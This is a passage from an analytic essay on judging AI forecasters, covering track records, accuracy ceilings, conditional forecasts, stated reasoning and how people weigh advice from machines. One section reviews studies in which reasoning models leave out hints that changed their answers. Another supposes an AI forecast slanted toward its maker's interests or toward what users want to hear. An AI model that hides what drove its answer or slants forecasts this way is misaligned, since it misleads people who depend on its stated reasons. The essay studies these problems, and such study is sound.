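Some low forecasts on this subject were sensible, however, because of how the question defined success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he put the chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium problem at 2% by 2027 but 40% by 2030. The question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had accepted the solution, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.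 His 2% will therefore look good even though AI solved one of the problems in 2026, and it would be a mistake to mark him down because of that news.

Superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did between summer 2025 and spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They still underestimated the pace of progress on one measure, the length of software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time. When the panel's survey opened in April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median superforecaster expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year. A result published on 8 May put a new model at 3.1 hours.

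This probably doesn't help Alexander much with the treaty, because a treaty depends on governments. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a set of predictions for 2026 that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo was right about chatbots, AI agents and the cost of training, but he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. *AI 2027*, a later scenario that he helped to write, has been roughly right about the technology. But in the scenario China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and the real ones still compete with one another. Nardo says such forecasters have no special skill on some questions, including whether the US and China will negotiate over AI.

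Alexander can still say that nobody has tested AI forecasters on questions like this one, which is a reason to trust the forecasters less. But the experts' better record on AI benchmarks doesn't make his movement's view of the treaty more trustworthy.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The people with the best short-range records therefore had no shared view for you to adopt on these long-range questions.

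### Whether there is a ceiling on forecasting

In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of the error in forecasting is irreducible because events are partly random, and that people are already close to the best accuracy possible. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" on geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple software. This irreducible error is the luck term, q(1 − q), in the Brier score.

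Daniel Reeves argues in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that there is a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. He and his co-authors compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found that the markets were barely better. He thinks most events people care about are as hard to predict as next month's weather, and expects AI forecasters to become only slightly better than the best humans.

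Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a poor guide because leagues work to keep results uncertain, for example with salary caps. In Reeves's sports data, markets improved on a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 in Brier score. Metaculus's Pros improve on that constant forecast by 0.13, so there is evidently much more to know about world events than about football games. This is a good answer to the sports data, but we can't tell from it how much a forecaster could improve on the Pros.

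He estimates that room from loose analogies, such as how far chess programs have pulled ahead of the best players. If a market of very good forecasters gives an event a 50% chance, and the event is going to happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond the human level.

Alexander's lowest estimate, four points, is an average over moves in both directions, so individual forecasts can differ from the market by much more. Suppose that whenever an excellent market is at 50%, a calibrated AI forecasts 64% half the time and 36% the other half. Its average forecast for the events that happen is 54%, only four points above the market's. The AI could therefore regularly differ from the market by 14 points, and the AI's forecast would be the better one to use.

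Recent results don't settle the argument, because both sides expected AI to reach the level of top humans. Wilson found that the bots' gain on the Pros between spring and summer 2026 could easily have been luck (p = 0.784), so it is consistent with either a plateau or a continued rise. In July, Alexander expected the answer to begin to emerge within a year and be clear within two.

The ceiling doesn't matter much for your decision, because it would limit the AI's lead over the best human forecasters, and you are probably not one of them. If the AI is close to the ceiling, it makes few avoidable mistakes, so you have more reason to copy it. You also can't dismiss the gap between your 30% and the AI's 60% by saying that everyone is near the ceiling, because at least one of those forecasts is fifteen or more points from the best available one.

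A limit on how accurately anyone can forecast the distant future gives you a reason to distrust confident forecasts about it. If nobody can do much better than the base rate on a question, a good forecaster will stay close to that rate, and an AI forecast of 95% is probably overconfident when the base rate is much lower.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the event it is about. Suppose the treaty has a 6% chance if donors keep funding the campaign and a 1% chance if they stop, and they will stop if a forecaster they trust puts the chance below 3%. Then a forecast of 1% would be correct because the donors would stop, and a forecast of 6% would be correct because they would continue. The AI could be perfectly calibrated with either forecast, so the donors can't use its record to decide which one to want.

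Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose a health agency will act if a forecaster puts the chance of an epidemic at 20% or more, and that acting would cut the chance from 40% to 5%. A forecast of 40% would be wrong because the agency would act, and a forecast of 5% would be wrong because it wouldn't. No forecast is accurate in this case, but there is always an accurate one if the response grows smoothly with the forecast.

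You can ignore this for OpenAI's filing, since the company won't change its plans because of a forecast you read. It matters more when many people consult the same system, or when you are one of the people whose decisions the forecast depends on. It then helps to ask for a separate forecast for each action you might take.

### Conditional forecasts

Those two forecasts are conditional, which makes them hard to score. If you ask what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget, and what will happen if it doesn't, you can score at most one of the answers. When the conditions rarely come true, the record of scored forecasts is much shorter. By the earlier calculation, you would need 84 scored questions to show that an AI was better than you when its forecasts and yours were thirty points apart. If each condition has a one-in-ten chance of coming true, you would have to ask roughly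 840 questions to get that many.

AI forecasters also seem to be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that they did significantly worse in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year before his November essay, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to thought that AI had improved but was still behind top superforecasters.

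Even a correct conditional forecast may not be the advice you need. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking an AI how likely the Democrats would be to win the presidency if they nominated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and how likely if they nominated Gavin Newsom. The AI might reason that the party would choose a socialist only in an economic crisis, when voters would be blaming the Republicans anyway. It could then give Ocasio-Cortez 90% and Newsom 50%, even if Newsom would do better in any given economy. A party that chose its candidate by these numbers would nominate the weaker one.

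The party wants a causal forecast, which holds everything else fixed and changes only the candidate. An AI can approximate one by making a separate forecast for each combination of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for software. The result still can't be graded in the real world, because nobody can rerun an election. The Institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Good results would be encouraging, but they might not carry over to a real economy, which doesn't have a game's fixed rules.

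### Discounting a record by distance

When your question is unlike the tested ones, you can treat the AI's forecast as its usual forecast plus some extra error. If the AI is calibrated on tested questions and the extra error is as likely to go up as down, then

discounted forecast = base rate + S/(S + v) × (AI's forecast − base rate)

Here S is the average squared distance between the AI's forecasts and the base rate on tested questions, and v is the average squared size of the extra error. This is the same kind of shrinkage as for a short record, except that v doesn't average out as the record grows, as luck does. For example, ten thousand graded forecasts about elections leave you just as unsure how the AI will do on treaties.

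The formula falls back on the base rate, which is right if your own forecast is as unreliable as the AI's on this kind of question. It often is for long-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

If you know the subject well, you can use your own forecast as the fallback instead. You then add v to the AI's avoidable error and recalculate the weights. If your mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, the earlier figures of 0.06 for your avoidable error and 0.0225 for the AI's give the AI a weight of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.0225 + v).

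Suppose the AI says 60%, you say 30%, the base rate is 20%, and the AI's forecasts typically fall 20 points from the base rate, so that S is 0.04. To isolate the effect of distance, keep those numbers the same for four different questions about OpenAI:

| Question | Typical extra error | Falling back on the base rate | Falling back on your own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it file before 15 March? | None | 60% | 52% |
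| Will it file by then if share prices first drop by a tenth? | 10 points | 52% | 49% |
| Will it be among the ten most valuable companies in 2030? | 20 points | 40% | 45% |
| Will it be among them in 2040? | 40 points | 28% | 37% |

The extra errors are guesses, and you will usually have to guess too. The best guide is the AI's scores on the most similar questions that have resolved. You can also ask several AI systems. If they disagree widely, the extra error is probably large, but agreement doesn't show that it is small, because they may all be making the same mistake. If a question is unusual in two unrelated ways, you add the squares of the two extra errors and take the square root, so errors of 10 and 20 points combine to about 22.

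If forecasters tend to err in a known direction on a subject, as they do with AI progress, you should correct for that first, because the formula only handles errors that could go either way. The discount also applies to confident answers. If the AI gave 90% for the 2040 question, falling back on the base rate would lower that to 34%.

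## What changes when the reasoning is unclear

An AI's record lets you estimate how good its forecasts are on average. To judge whether its 60% forecast for OpenAI's filing is better or worse than that average, you would normally look at its reasons. Without reasons you can trust, you have to rely on the record, which is short in this case.

### What you can learn from reasons

Reasons help you work out which of your facts the AI already has. Suppose you know that a judge has postponed a hearing about OpenAI's corporate structure until 20 March. You think a delay like that is twice as likely if the company is going to miss the date as if it is going to meet it. If the AI overlooked the delay, its odds should fall from 1.5 to 0.75, which is 43%. If it already allowed for the delay, you should stay at 60%. If you have only the number, and think there is a 30% chance that the AI missed the news,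 your forecast should be 55%. (This assumes that the AI was as likely to arrive at 60% either way, and that you have nothing else to add.)

Now suppose the AI gives reasons and they don't mention the hearing. Your forecast then depends on how often it leaves out a fact that it used:

| How often the AI leaves out a fact it used | Your forecast |
|---|---|
| Never | 43% |
| A quarter of the time | 49% |
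| Three-quarters of the time | 54% |
| Always | 55% |

With complete reasons, you would always know whether to use 43% or 60%, which would improve your expected Brier score by about 0.006. That is a large gain for this subject. In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.8, knowing the best weights improved the expected score by only about 0.002 over copying the AI.

You can also see from the reasons whether the AI has answered a different question. American companies can send the regulator a confidential draft before they file publicly. If your question counts only public filings, and the AI's reasons concern only the confidential draft, its 60% may be a good forecast of whether the company will submit a draft. If you think only half of such drafts would lead to a public filing by 15 March, your forecast would be 30%.

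A third use of the reasoning is to check the method. The AI may have started from how quickly ordinary technology companies file to go public after hiring banks, and you may doubt that OpenAI, given its ownership, belongs among them. De Neufville adds that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. You can't tell from a 60% forecast alone which news should change your mind.

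### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers think you can do without reasons if the source is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call their version of this view computational reliabilism. It concerns computer simulations, which involve far more steps than anyone could check. They argue that you are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it tends to produce a high proportion of true results. They borrow an example from Alvin Goldman. If a reliable machine made your espresso, your next cup will probably be good too, and you don't need to know how the machine works.

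A 60% forecast is neither true nor false, so reliability has to mean good calibration and a good score. A strong point in the view's favour is that a long record already reflects the errors bad reasoning causes. If an AI misreads one question in twenty, its score over 300 questions reflects about fifteen misreadings. If it still beats you, you will do better on average by using its numbers than by ignoring them. A record of 20 questions is much less reassuring, because more than a third of such records would contain no misreadings.

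Durán and Formanek don't rely on the record alone. They list four sources of reliability:

- tests that the program does what its designers intended and that its results match observations
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge

One example of agreement is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individuals and the other tracking populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but one had 5% to 10% more people infected, so you could rely on the timing more than the size.

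A closed AI with a short record does badly on this list. You can't inspect the program, it has little history, and its agreement with other AIs is weak support because AIs make many of the same mistakes. The only remaining source is the builder's expertise, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself. By their standard, you would not yet be justified in trusting such an AI without seeing its reasons.

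A high score may not be enough either. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from other people. It was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still calls it unreliable, because no scientific knowledge connects facial features with being a criminal. A forecasting record can mislead in a similar way, since an AI that leaned towards "no" on every question would look skilful over a season in which little happened.

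*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) raises the most practical objection. Reliability settles a disagreement only if one side is demonstrably more reliable, and which side that is may depend on which cases you count. A medical system could be more accurate than doctors across the whole population but less accurate for patients with one disease. Your AI may have been more accurate than you overall, less accurate on questions about companies, and answered only two questions about share listings. Narrower groups of questions are more relevant to OpenAI's filing, but they give you less evidence about who is more reliable.

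A system with a good record can also have a flaw that nothing has triggered yet. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight because it reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software's storage format. Engineers could have found the flaw by checking the code, but not by studying Ariane 4's successful flights.

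*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) lists opacity about errors among the view's three main difficulties. If an AI gives a 95% chance to something that doesn't happen, and you don't know why, you can't tell whether the same problem affects its forecast about OpenAI. If you could see its reasoning, you might find that it had misread a sports schedule, and keep deferring to it about OpenAI.

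*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) presents a more cautious version of the view, in which reliability gives you a defeasible reason to use an output, meaning one that other evidence can outweigh. This version is easier to accept, and it allows you to give the AI most of the weight instead of all of it.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the forecast

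Reasons are useful in these ways only if they helped produce the forecast. Researchers often test this by giving a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert chose C. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

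*Lie to Me* (2026) describes another team's finding that DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This pattern would be unhelpful in a forecast, because you would read about the rumour that the AI rejected but not about the market price that it relied on.

Other researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the middle of the argument, the argument probably didn't produce it. According to *Lie to Me*, the results depend on the model, the task and how the reasoning is structured, so tests on exam questions can't establish how faithful a forecaster's reasons are.

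In one test, three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that don't reason at length, though the test used only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative despite such failures. When METR made the hints so complicated that a model had to write out some work to use them, the model's reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint.

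The same distinction probably applies to forecasts. An AI can hardly combine five articles into a forecast without writing something about them, but it can move towards a price in its prompt without mentioning it. It can also use a memory of the outcome without mentioning it, as in the tests by Li and colleagues. So if an AI's working notes don't mention a document, it probably didn't use it, but the absence of a price from the notes is only weak evidence that the AI ignored the price.

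However, you may not see the model's working notes, because many systems show only a finished explanation that the model writes after its thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about how far that explanation can diverge from the thinking.

### Whether better explanations go with better forecasts

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), Karvetski, Huang and colleagues studied 55,463 explanations that people wrote for their forecasts in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. They listed sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past cases to work out a base rate or relying on gut feeling. GPT-4o scored each explanation 0, 1 or 2 on every pattern, and a statistical model combined the scores into a single measure of quality, at a total cost of about $400.

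The quality of an explanation correlated at 0.19 with the forecast's accuracy relative to other recent forecasts on the same question. For forecasters with at least ten explained forecasts in a season, the correlation between average quality and average accuracy was 0.51. Older methods of analysing text gave correlations of 0.06 and 0.39.

A correlation of 0.19 is low, but luck has a large effect on any single forecast. Karvetski and colleagues also compared explanations with past accuracy, using each season to predict the next:

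| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of explanations | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |

A season of scores is a better guide to a forecaster's skill than the forecaster's explanations are, but the explanations are a reasonable substitute when you don't have those scores.

The team then tried using these measures to select forecasts. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the best ten or twenty by one of the measures, and combined them. Choosing people by their past accuracy or the average quality of their explanations gave the clearest gains. Choosing forecasts by their individual explanations did little, especially when the team combined them by taking the median. This is because bad explanations are more informative about accuracy than good ones.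 When the team sorted forecasts into nine groups by explanation quality, the Brier score improved by 0.09 between the worst group and the third worst, but by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. A quality score is therefore most useful for removing terrible forecasts, and the median already ignores most of those.

Human readers were worse judges than the automated measure in this tournament. Other forecasters rated a smaller set of explanations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the automated measure. Readers preferred longer explanations (their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count), but length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Readers in a separate 2025 study also preferred longer explanations. They did slightly better than the automated measure on single forecasts (0.19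 against 0.16) but worse at identifying good forecasters.

People wrote all these explanations, and an AI's explanation probably reveals less about the quality of its forecast. Nearly every AI explanation is long, fluent and full of facts, which are features that readers overrate. AI explanations are also unlikely to appeal to gut feeling, which was one of the warning signs that made the measure work. A careless explanation from an AI is still a reason to doubt the forecast, but a polished one is weak evidence that the forecast is good.

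One of the best signs of accuracy was whether the forecast matched the explanation, which you can easily check yourself. If the AI lists four serious obstacles to a filing and one point in favour but gives it a 60% chance, it's reasonable to ask how it got that number.

### Checks that need no outcomes

You can also test an AI by changing what you ask it, without waiting for any question to resolve.

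**Related questions.** You can also ask the AI for the chance that OpenAI will *not* file before 15 March. If it answers 55% after giving 60% for filing, its two forecasts add up to 115%. Someone who paid 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if OpenAI files, and 55 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, would lose 15 cents whatever happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) uses the size of this certain loss to measure inconsistency, and reports that more consistent language models also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. Here the second answer implies a 45% chance of filing, so you could use a figure between the two, about 52%.

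Conditional forecasts are a harder test of consistency. Suppose the AI gives a 20% chance that share prices will first drop by a tenth, a 40% chance that OpenAI will file in time if that happens, and a 55% chance if it doesn't. Together these imply a 52% chance that OpenAI will file in time, so an overall forecast of 60% would be inconsistent with them. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. An AI that answered 50% to everything would pass the first test, and one that relied on a false report could give consistent forecasts based on it. The scaffold may also adjust the numbers to fit together before you see them.

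Running the AI several times on the same question shows how much of the 60% is due to chance. In the system that Alur and colleagues built, single runs typically strayed about seven points from the system's average, judging by the gain from averaging ten runs. If your AI's runs stray by twenty, it is better to average several before using the result. Repetition won't expose a mistake that every run makes, such as trusting the same outdated article.

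You can run an old and a new version side by side in the same way. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when nobody can explain why a new version answers the same question differently. You may not need the explanation if the versions rarely differ. The square roots of their Brier scores can't be further apart than the root-mean-square gap between their forecasts. If the old version scored 0.1225 and the gap is 3 percentage points, the new one scored no worse than 0.144 on the same questions. With a gap of 15 points, it could have scored as badly as 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

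One way to test the forecast is to reword the question by putting the resolution rules first, leaving out the background, or asking whether OpenAI will "miss" the deadline instead of whether it will meet it. A large change in the implied chance of meeting the deadline suggests that the AI has misunderstood the rules or is reacting to the phrasing. Averages of several runs are more reliable to compare than single runs, but when single runs stray by seven points, even two averages of ten runs will often differ by three. This test won't detect a misunderstanding that persists in every wording, and a careless rewording may change the question, in which case the answer should change too.

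You can test how much an AI's forecast depends on the market price by running the AI with the price and then without it, blocking betting sites from its searches. Suppose the market is at 55% and the AI's forecast falls from 60% to 35% when it can't see the price. Most of the forecast then came from traders, so it doesn't count as separate support if you have already used the price yourself. This test is better evidence than a close match between the AI's forecasts and market prices, which, as Dominus warns, doesn't show how the AI made its forecasts. The test can fail if a news article quotes the odds. It also can't show whether the AI was wrong to use the price, which is often the right thing to do.

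One way to test whether the AI has accounted for the postponed hearing is to tell it about the postponement. If its forecast stays at 60%, it had probably already accounted for the postponement or treats the hearing as irrelevant. If its forecast falls to 43%, it had not accounted for the postponement and gives it the same weight as you do. You can then tell the AI in a new conversation that the hearing went ahead. If it would have put the chance of a postponement at 30%, its forecast should rise to about 67%, so that the two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, average 60%. An AI that lowers its forecast both times is reacting to the mention of a hearing, regardless of what happened. This test is limited because an AI may pay more attention to a fact in your message than to the same fact in a search result.

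You can test a stated reason by asking the AI to assume it is false. If the AI explains a 60% forecast by citing a report that OpenAI has hired banks, and the forecast stays at 60% without that report, the report had little effect on the forecast.

All this takes perhaps sixty runs. FutureSearch's system cost $8 per answer, so at that price sixty runs would cost nearly $500. That makes sense only for an important decision or for an AI you expect to use often.

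### A source with an interest in the answer

If your AI runs on a model made by OpenAI, and OpenAI would like investors to expect a filing soon, the AI's forecast of that filing could be biased even if nobody meant to deceive you. OpenAI might have trained its models to describe its plans favorably. Or its lawyers might have wanted the models to avoid predictions about its shares, which could pull every such forecast towards 50%. Other AI companies might trade in the markets their systems forecast. Training on people's ratings can also teach a model to give the answers users seem to want.

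None of this would change an average score much. Suppose one question in a hundred touches the maker's interests, and the AI's forecasts on those questions are thirty points too high. Its Brier score would be worse by 0.09 on those questions, but by only 0.0009 over the whole record. If score differences have a standard deviation of 0.17 per question, as in the earlier examples, you would need about 280,000 questions to detect the overall difference.

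Bias in the maker's favour is much easier to detect when the questions that touch the maker's interests are checked separately. If the forecasts on those questions are thirty points too high, about 21 resolved questions would usually be enough to show it. But a record of 2,100 questions would contain only 21 such questions, and a short record may contain none.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a similar problem for reliabilism. He argued that some errors are too rare to affect a system's average but so serious that we should stop trusting it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) gives the example of a face-recognition system with an excellent record that identifies an innocent person as a criminal.

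Durán replies that you can rerun the system under similar conditions. If the error disappears, it was bad luck and you can keep trusting the system. If it recurs, something is systematically wrong, and the next step is to look for a safeguard that was missing or unsuitable. In one of his cases, the NarxCare system wrongly flagged a patient for misusing drugs because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Anyone who saw the list of prescriptions could have spotted the mistake.

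This helps only after someone has recognised the error. You can't know before 15 March that 60% is a serious mistake. An AI that favours its maker will probably do so every time you run it, and that consistency could even reassure you.

Comparing its forecasts with those of another company's AI is more useful. If the two usually differ by three points, but yours is fifteen points higher whenever the question is about OpenAI, its maker's interests are a plausible explanation. You can also change the company's name in the question and keep the other facts, though a model may still recognise OpenAI from the description.

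If you can't run these tests, you can adjust the forecast for the risk of bias. If you think there is a one in five chance that the maker's interests have raised the AI's forecast by 30 points, you would lower it from 60% to 54% before combining it with your own. You don't need this correction if the forecast goes against the maker's interests. If the same AI had put the chance of a filing at 10%, OpenAI's wish for investors to expect one would be no reason to think the figure was too low.

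## How people weight advice from people and machines

You could work out that the AI's 60% deserves most of the weight and still end up at 40%, because people usually move too little towards someone else's number. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the adviser's number that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

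If you raise your forecast from 30% to 40% after the AI gives 60%, you have moved 10 of the 30 points between your forecast and the AI's, so your weight of advice is one third. Ignoring the AI would give a weight of 0 and copying it a weight of 1. Researchers usually count anyone who moves past the adviser's number as having copied it, so they can't use the measure to identify people who had a good reason to go further.

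### How far people move

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training in a judgment task, then tested them with advice but no feedback. Everyone sensibly took more advice from advisers who had more experience than they did. But even the experienced people took some advice from novices, apparently because they didn't like to reject help completely. They also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, as if to share the responsibility for a mistake. But the weight that gives the most accurate forecast doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

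Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the name "egocentric discounting" for people's general tendency to give advice less weight than their own opinion. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reviewed later experiments and put the average weight of advice at 30–35%, when people would generally have done best with 50%.

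The 50% benchmark assumes that the adviser is a randomly chosen person, about as accurate as you are. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on these experiments, points out that many of them use expert advisers, whose advice should get more than half the weight.

An average of 30% could come from very different behaviour. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them. How much accuracy they lose depends on the mixture. Suppose you and an adviser are equally accurate and unbiased, so that an equal split is best:

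| How a group reaches an average weight of 30% | Share of the possible gain in squared error |
|---|---|
| Everyone moves 30% of the way | 84% |
| Four in ten ignore the advice and six in ten split equally | 60% |
| Seven in ten ignore the advice and three in ten copy it | None |

The gain from moving a fraction a of the way toward the adviser's estimate is proportional to a(1 − a), for any correlation below 1 between the two estimates' errors. A person who always moves a little too cautiously therefore loses very little accuracy. Most of the lost accuracy comes from people who choose one estimate when they can't tell which is better.

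Soll and Larrick compared averaging two judgments with choosing one, using a model based on how much the judges differ in accuracy, how likely you are to identify the better one, and how much their errors overlap. They found averaging more effective. But in the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.8, copying the AI is slightly better, scoring 0.123. Moving a third of the way toward the AI's forecast, as people typically do, scores about 0.135. Ignoring the AI scores 0.160, so the partial move achieves only about two-thirds of the possible improvement.

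### Why people hold on to their own number

People may discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, so their own estimate seems better supported. They may also think they are better than others at the task. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment that compared these two explanations and found neither adequate. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases.

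Having an opinion of your own seems to make it harder to use advice well. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked people to estimate the calories in foods such as an orange, using other people's estimates. Participants in a "blindfold" condition, who had no way to form their own estimate first, were more accurate than those who could. People with an opinion of their own also tend to give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If you do this, asking more AIs will hardly change your forecast, even when they are independent enough that it should.

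A third explanation is that people discount advice out of a habit that makes sense outside the experiments. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* suggests that people evolved to favour their own beliefs because others may want to mislead them. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* similarly argues that participants are used to situations where trusting too easily can be harmful, although they would earn more in the experiments by taking more advice. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it would fit almost any amount of discounting. It also doesn't justify giving an AI's forecast less weight if you have already lowered that forecast to account for its maker's interest in the answer.

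### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people were less likely to choose an algorithm's forecasts over a person's after seeing the algorithm make mistakes, although it was more accurate on average. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. The human forecasts were either the participant's own or another participant's, and participants were more forgiving of human mistakes.

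Logg and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Half read that the estimate came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged 415 guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the estimate was attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference, which they called algorithm appreciation, in forecasts of song rankings and of who would find whom attractive. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected people to prefer human advice.

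The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so both groups would have been most accurate if they had moved their estimates almost all the way to the advice. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than human advice, but still less than half the weight in their final estimates.

The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey | Logg and colleagues' main experiments |
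|---|---|---|
| What people had seen | In the key conditions, the algorithm's mistakes | No track record |
| What they decided | Which forecast to use | How far to move |
| What they compared | An algorithm with themselves or another participant | An algorithm's advice with the same advice from people |

The most important difference was probably whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and co-authors' control groups, where people hadn't seen the algorithm perform, they chose it more often than the human forecast. The preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg and colleagues made people choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly also took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

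Harvey and De Baets note in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* that feedback turned people against algorithms in tasks where they predicted an outcome from a set of clues, but had the opposite effect in studies of time series, such as monthly sales. The method may have caused the difference, because people chose a forecaster in the first group of studies and could adjust their own forecasts towards advice in the second.

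Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice didn't predict whether or how they used it.

You have your own forecast to defend and have watched the AI make some mistakes, a situation that tends to make people averse to relying on it. Probability forecasts make this worse, because even a well-calibrated 60% forecast will look like a mistake about 40% of the time.

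### Forecasting with a language model's help

In an early trial in November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Some participants could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker chatbot that wouldn't give forecasts.

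People who used the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and people who used the bad one had an average error 28% lower. The bad assistant did better only because of one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, which is a much smaller number, and the bad assistant's inflated forecasts happened to move their answers in the right direction. Without that question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues removed the question only after seeing the data, but their explanation is convincing.

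The trial had no group without a chatbot, and it didn't compare people's accuracy with the assistants' own. A more recent pilot study did both. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, recruited students and other adults in Berkeley to forecast live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. They discussed the questions in teams of three, but each person gave their own forecast. Some teams had one of four language models to help them, and Ming sorted their members afterwards by how they had used it:

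| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AIs alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| The market | – | 0.035 |

The people with an AI averaged about 0.136 overall, only slightly better than the people without one and much worse than the AIs alone. Even those who supposedly adopted the AI's answer can't have copied it faithfully, since the worst of the four AIs scored 0.071. Those who used it to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. Ming thinks this last group used the AI to confirm what they already believed.

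The nine people in the best group did better than any of the AIs, but their lead over the AIs' average could be luck (p = 0.06). People in the same team influenced one another, so nine people provide less evidence than nine independent forecasters would. The markets were also live, so anyone who looked up the price and copied it could have scored about as well. Ming found that this group was more curious, more intellectually humble and better at taking other people's perspectives, and plans a larger trial to test the result.

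*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured the weights directly. In this experiment, 69 people forecast quantities between 0 and 1,000 as part of a university course, saw advice, and forecast again. In rounds with a single source of advice, the weights depended on how the researchers averaged them:

| Source of advice | Weight fitted to all rounds together | Weight of advice averaged by person |
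|---|---|---|
| A company's AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| A personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| A human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

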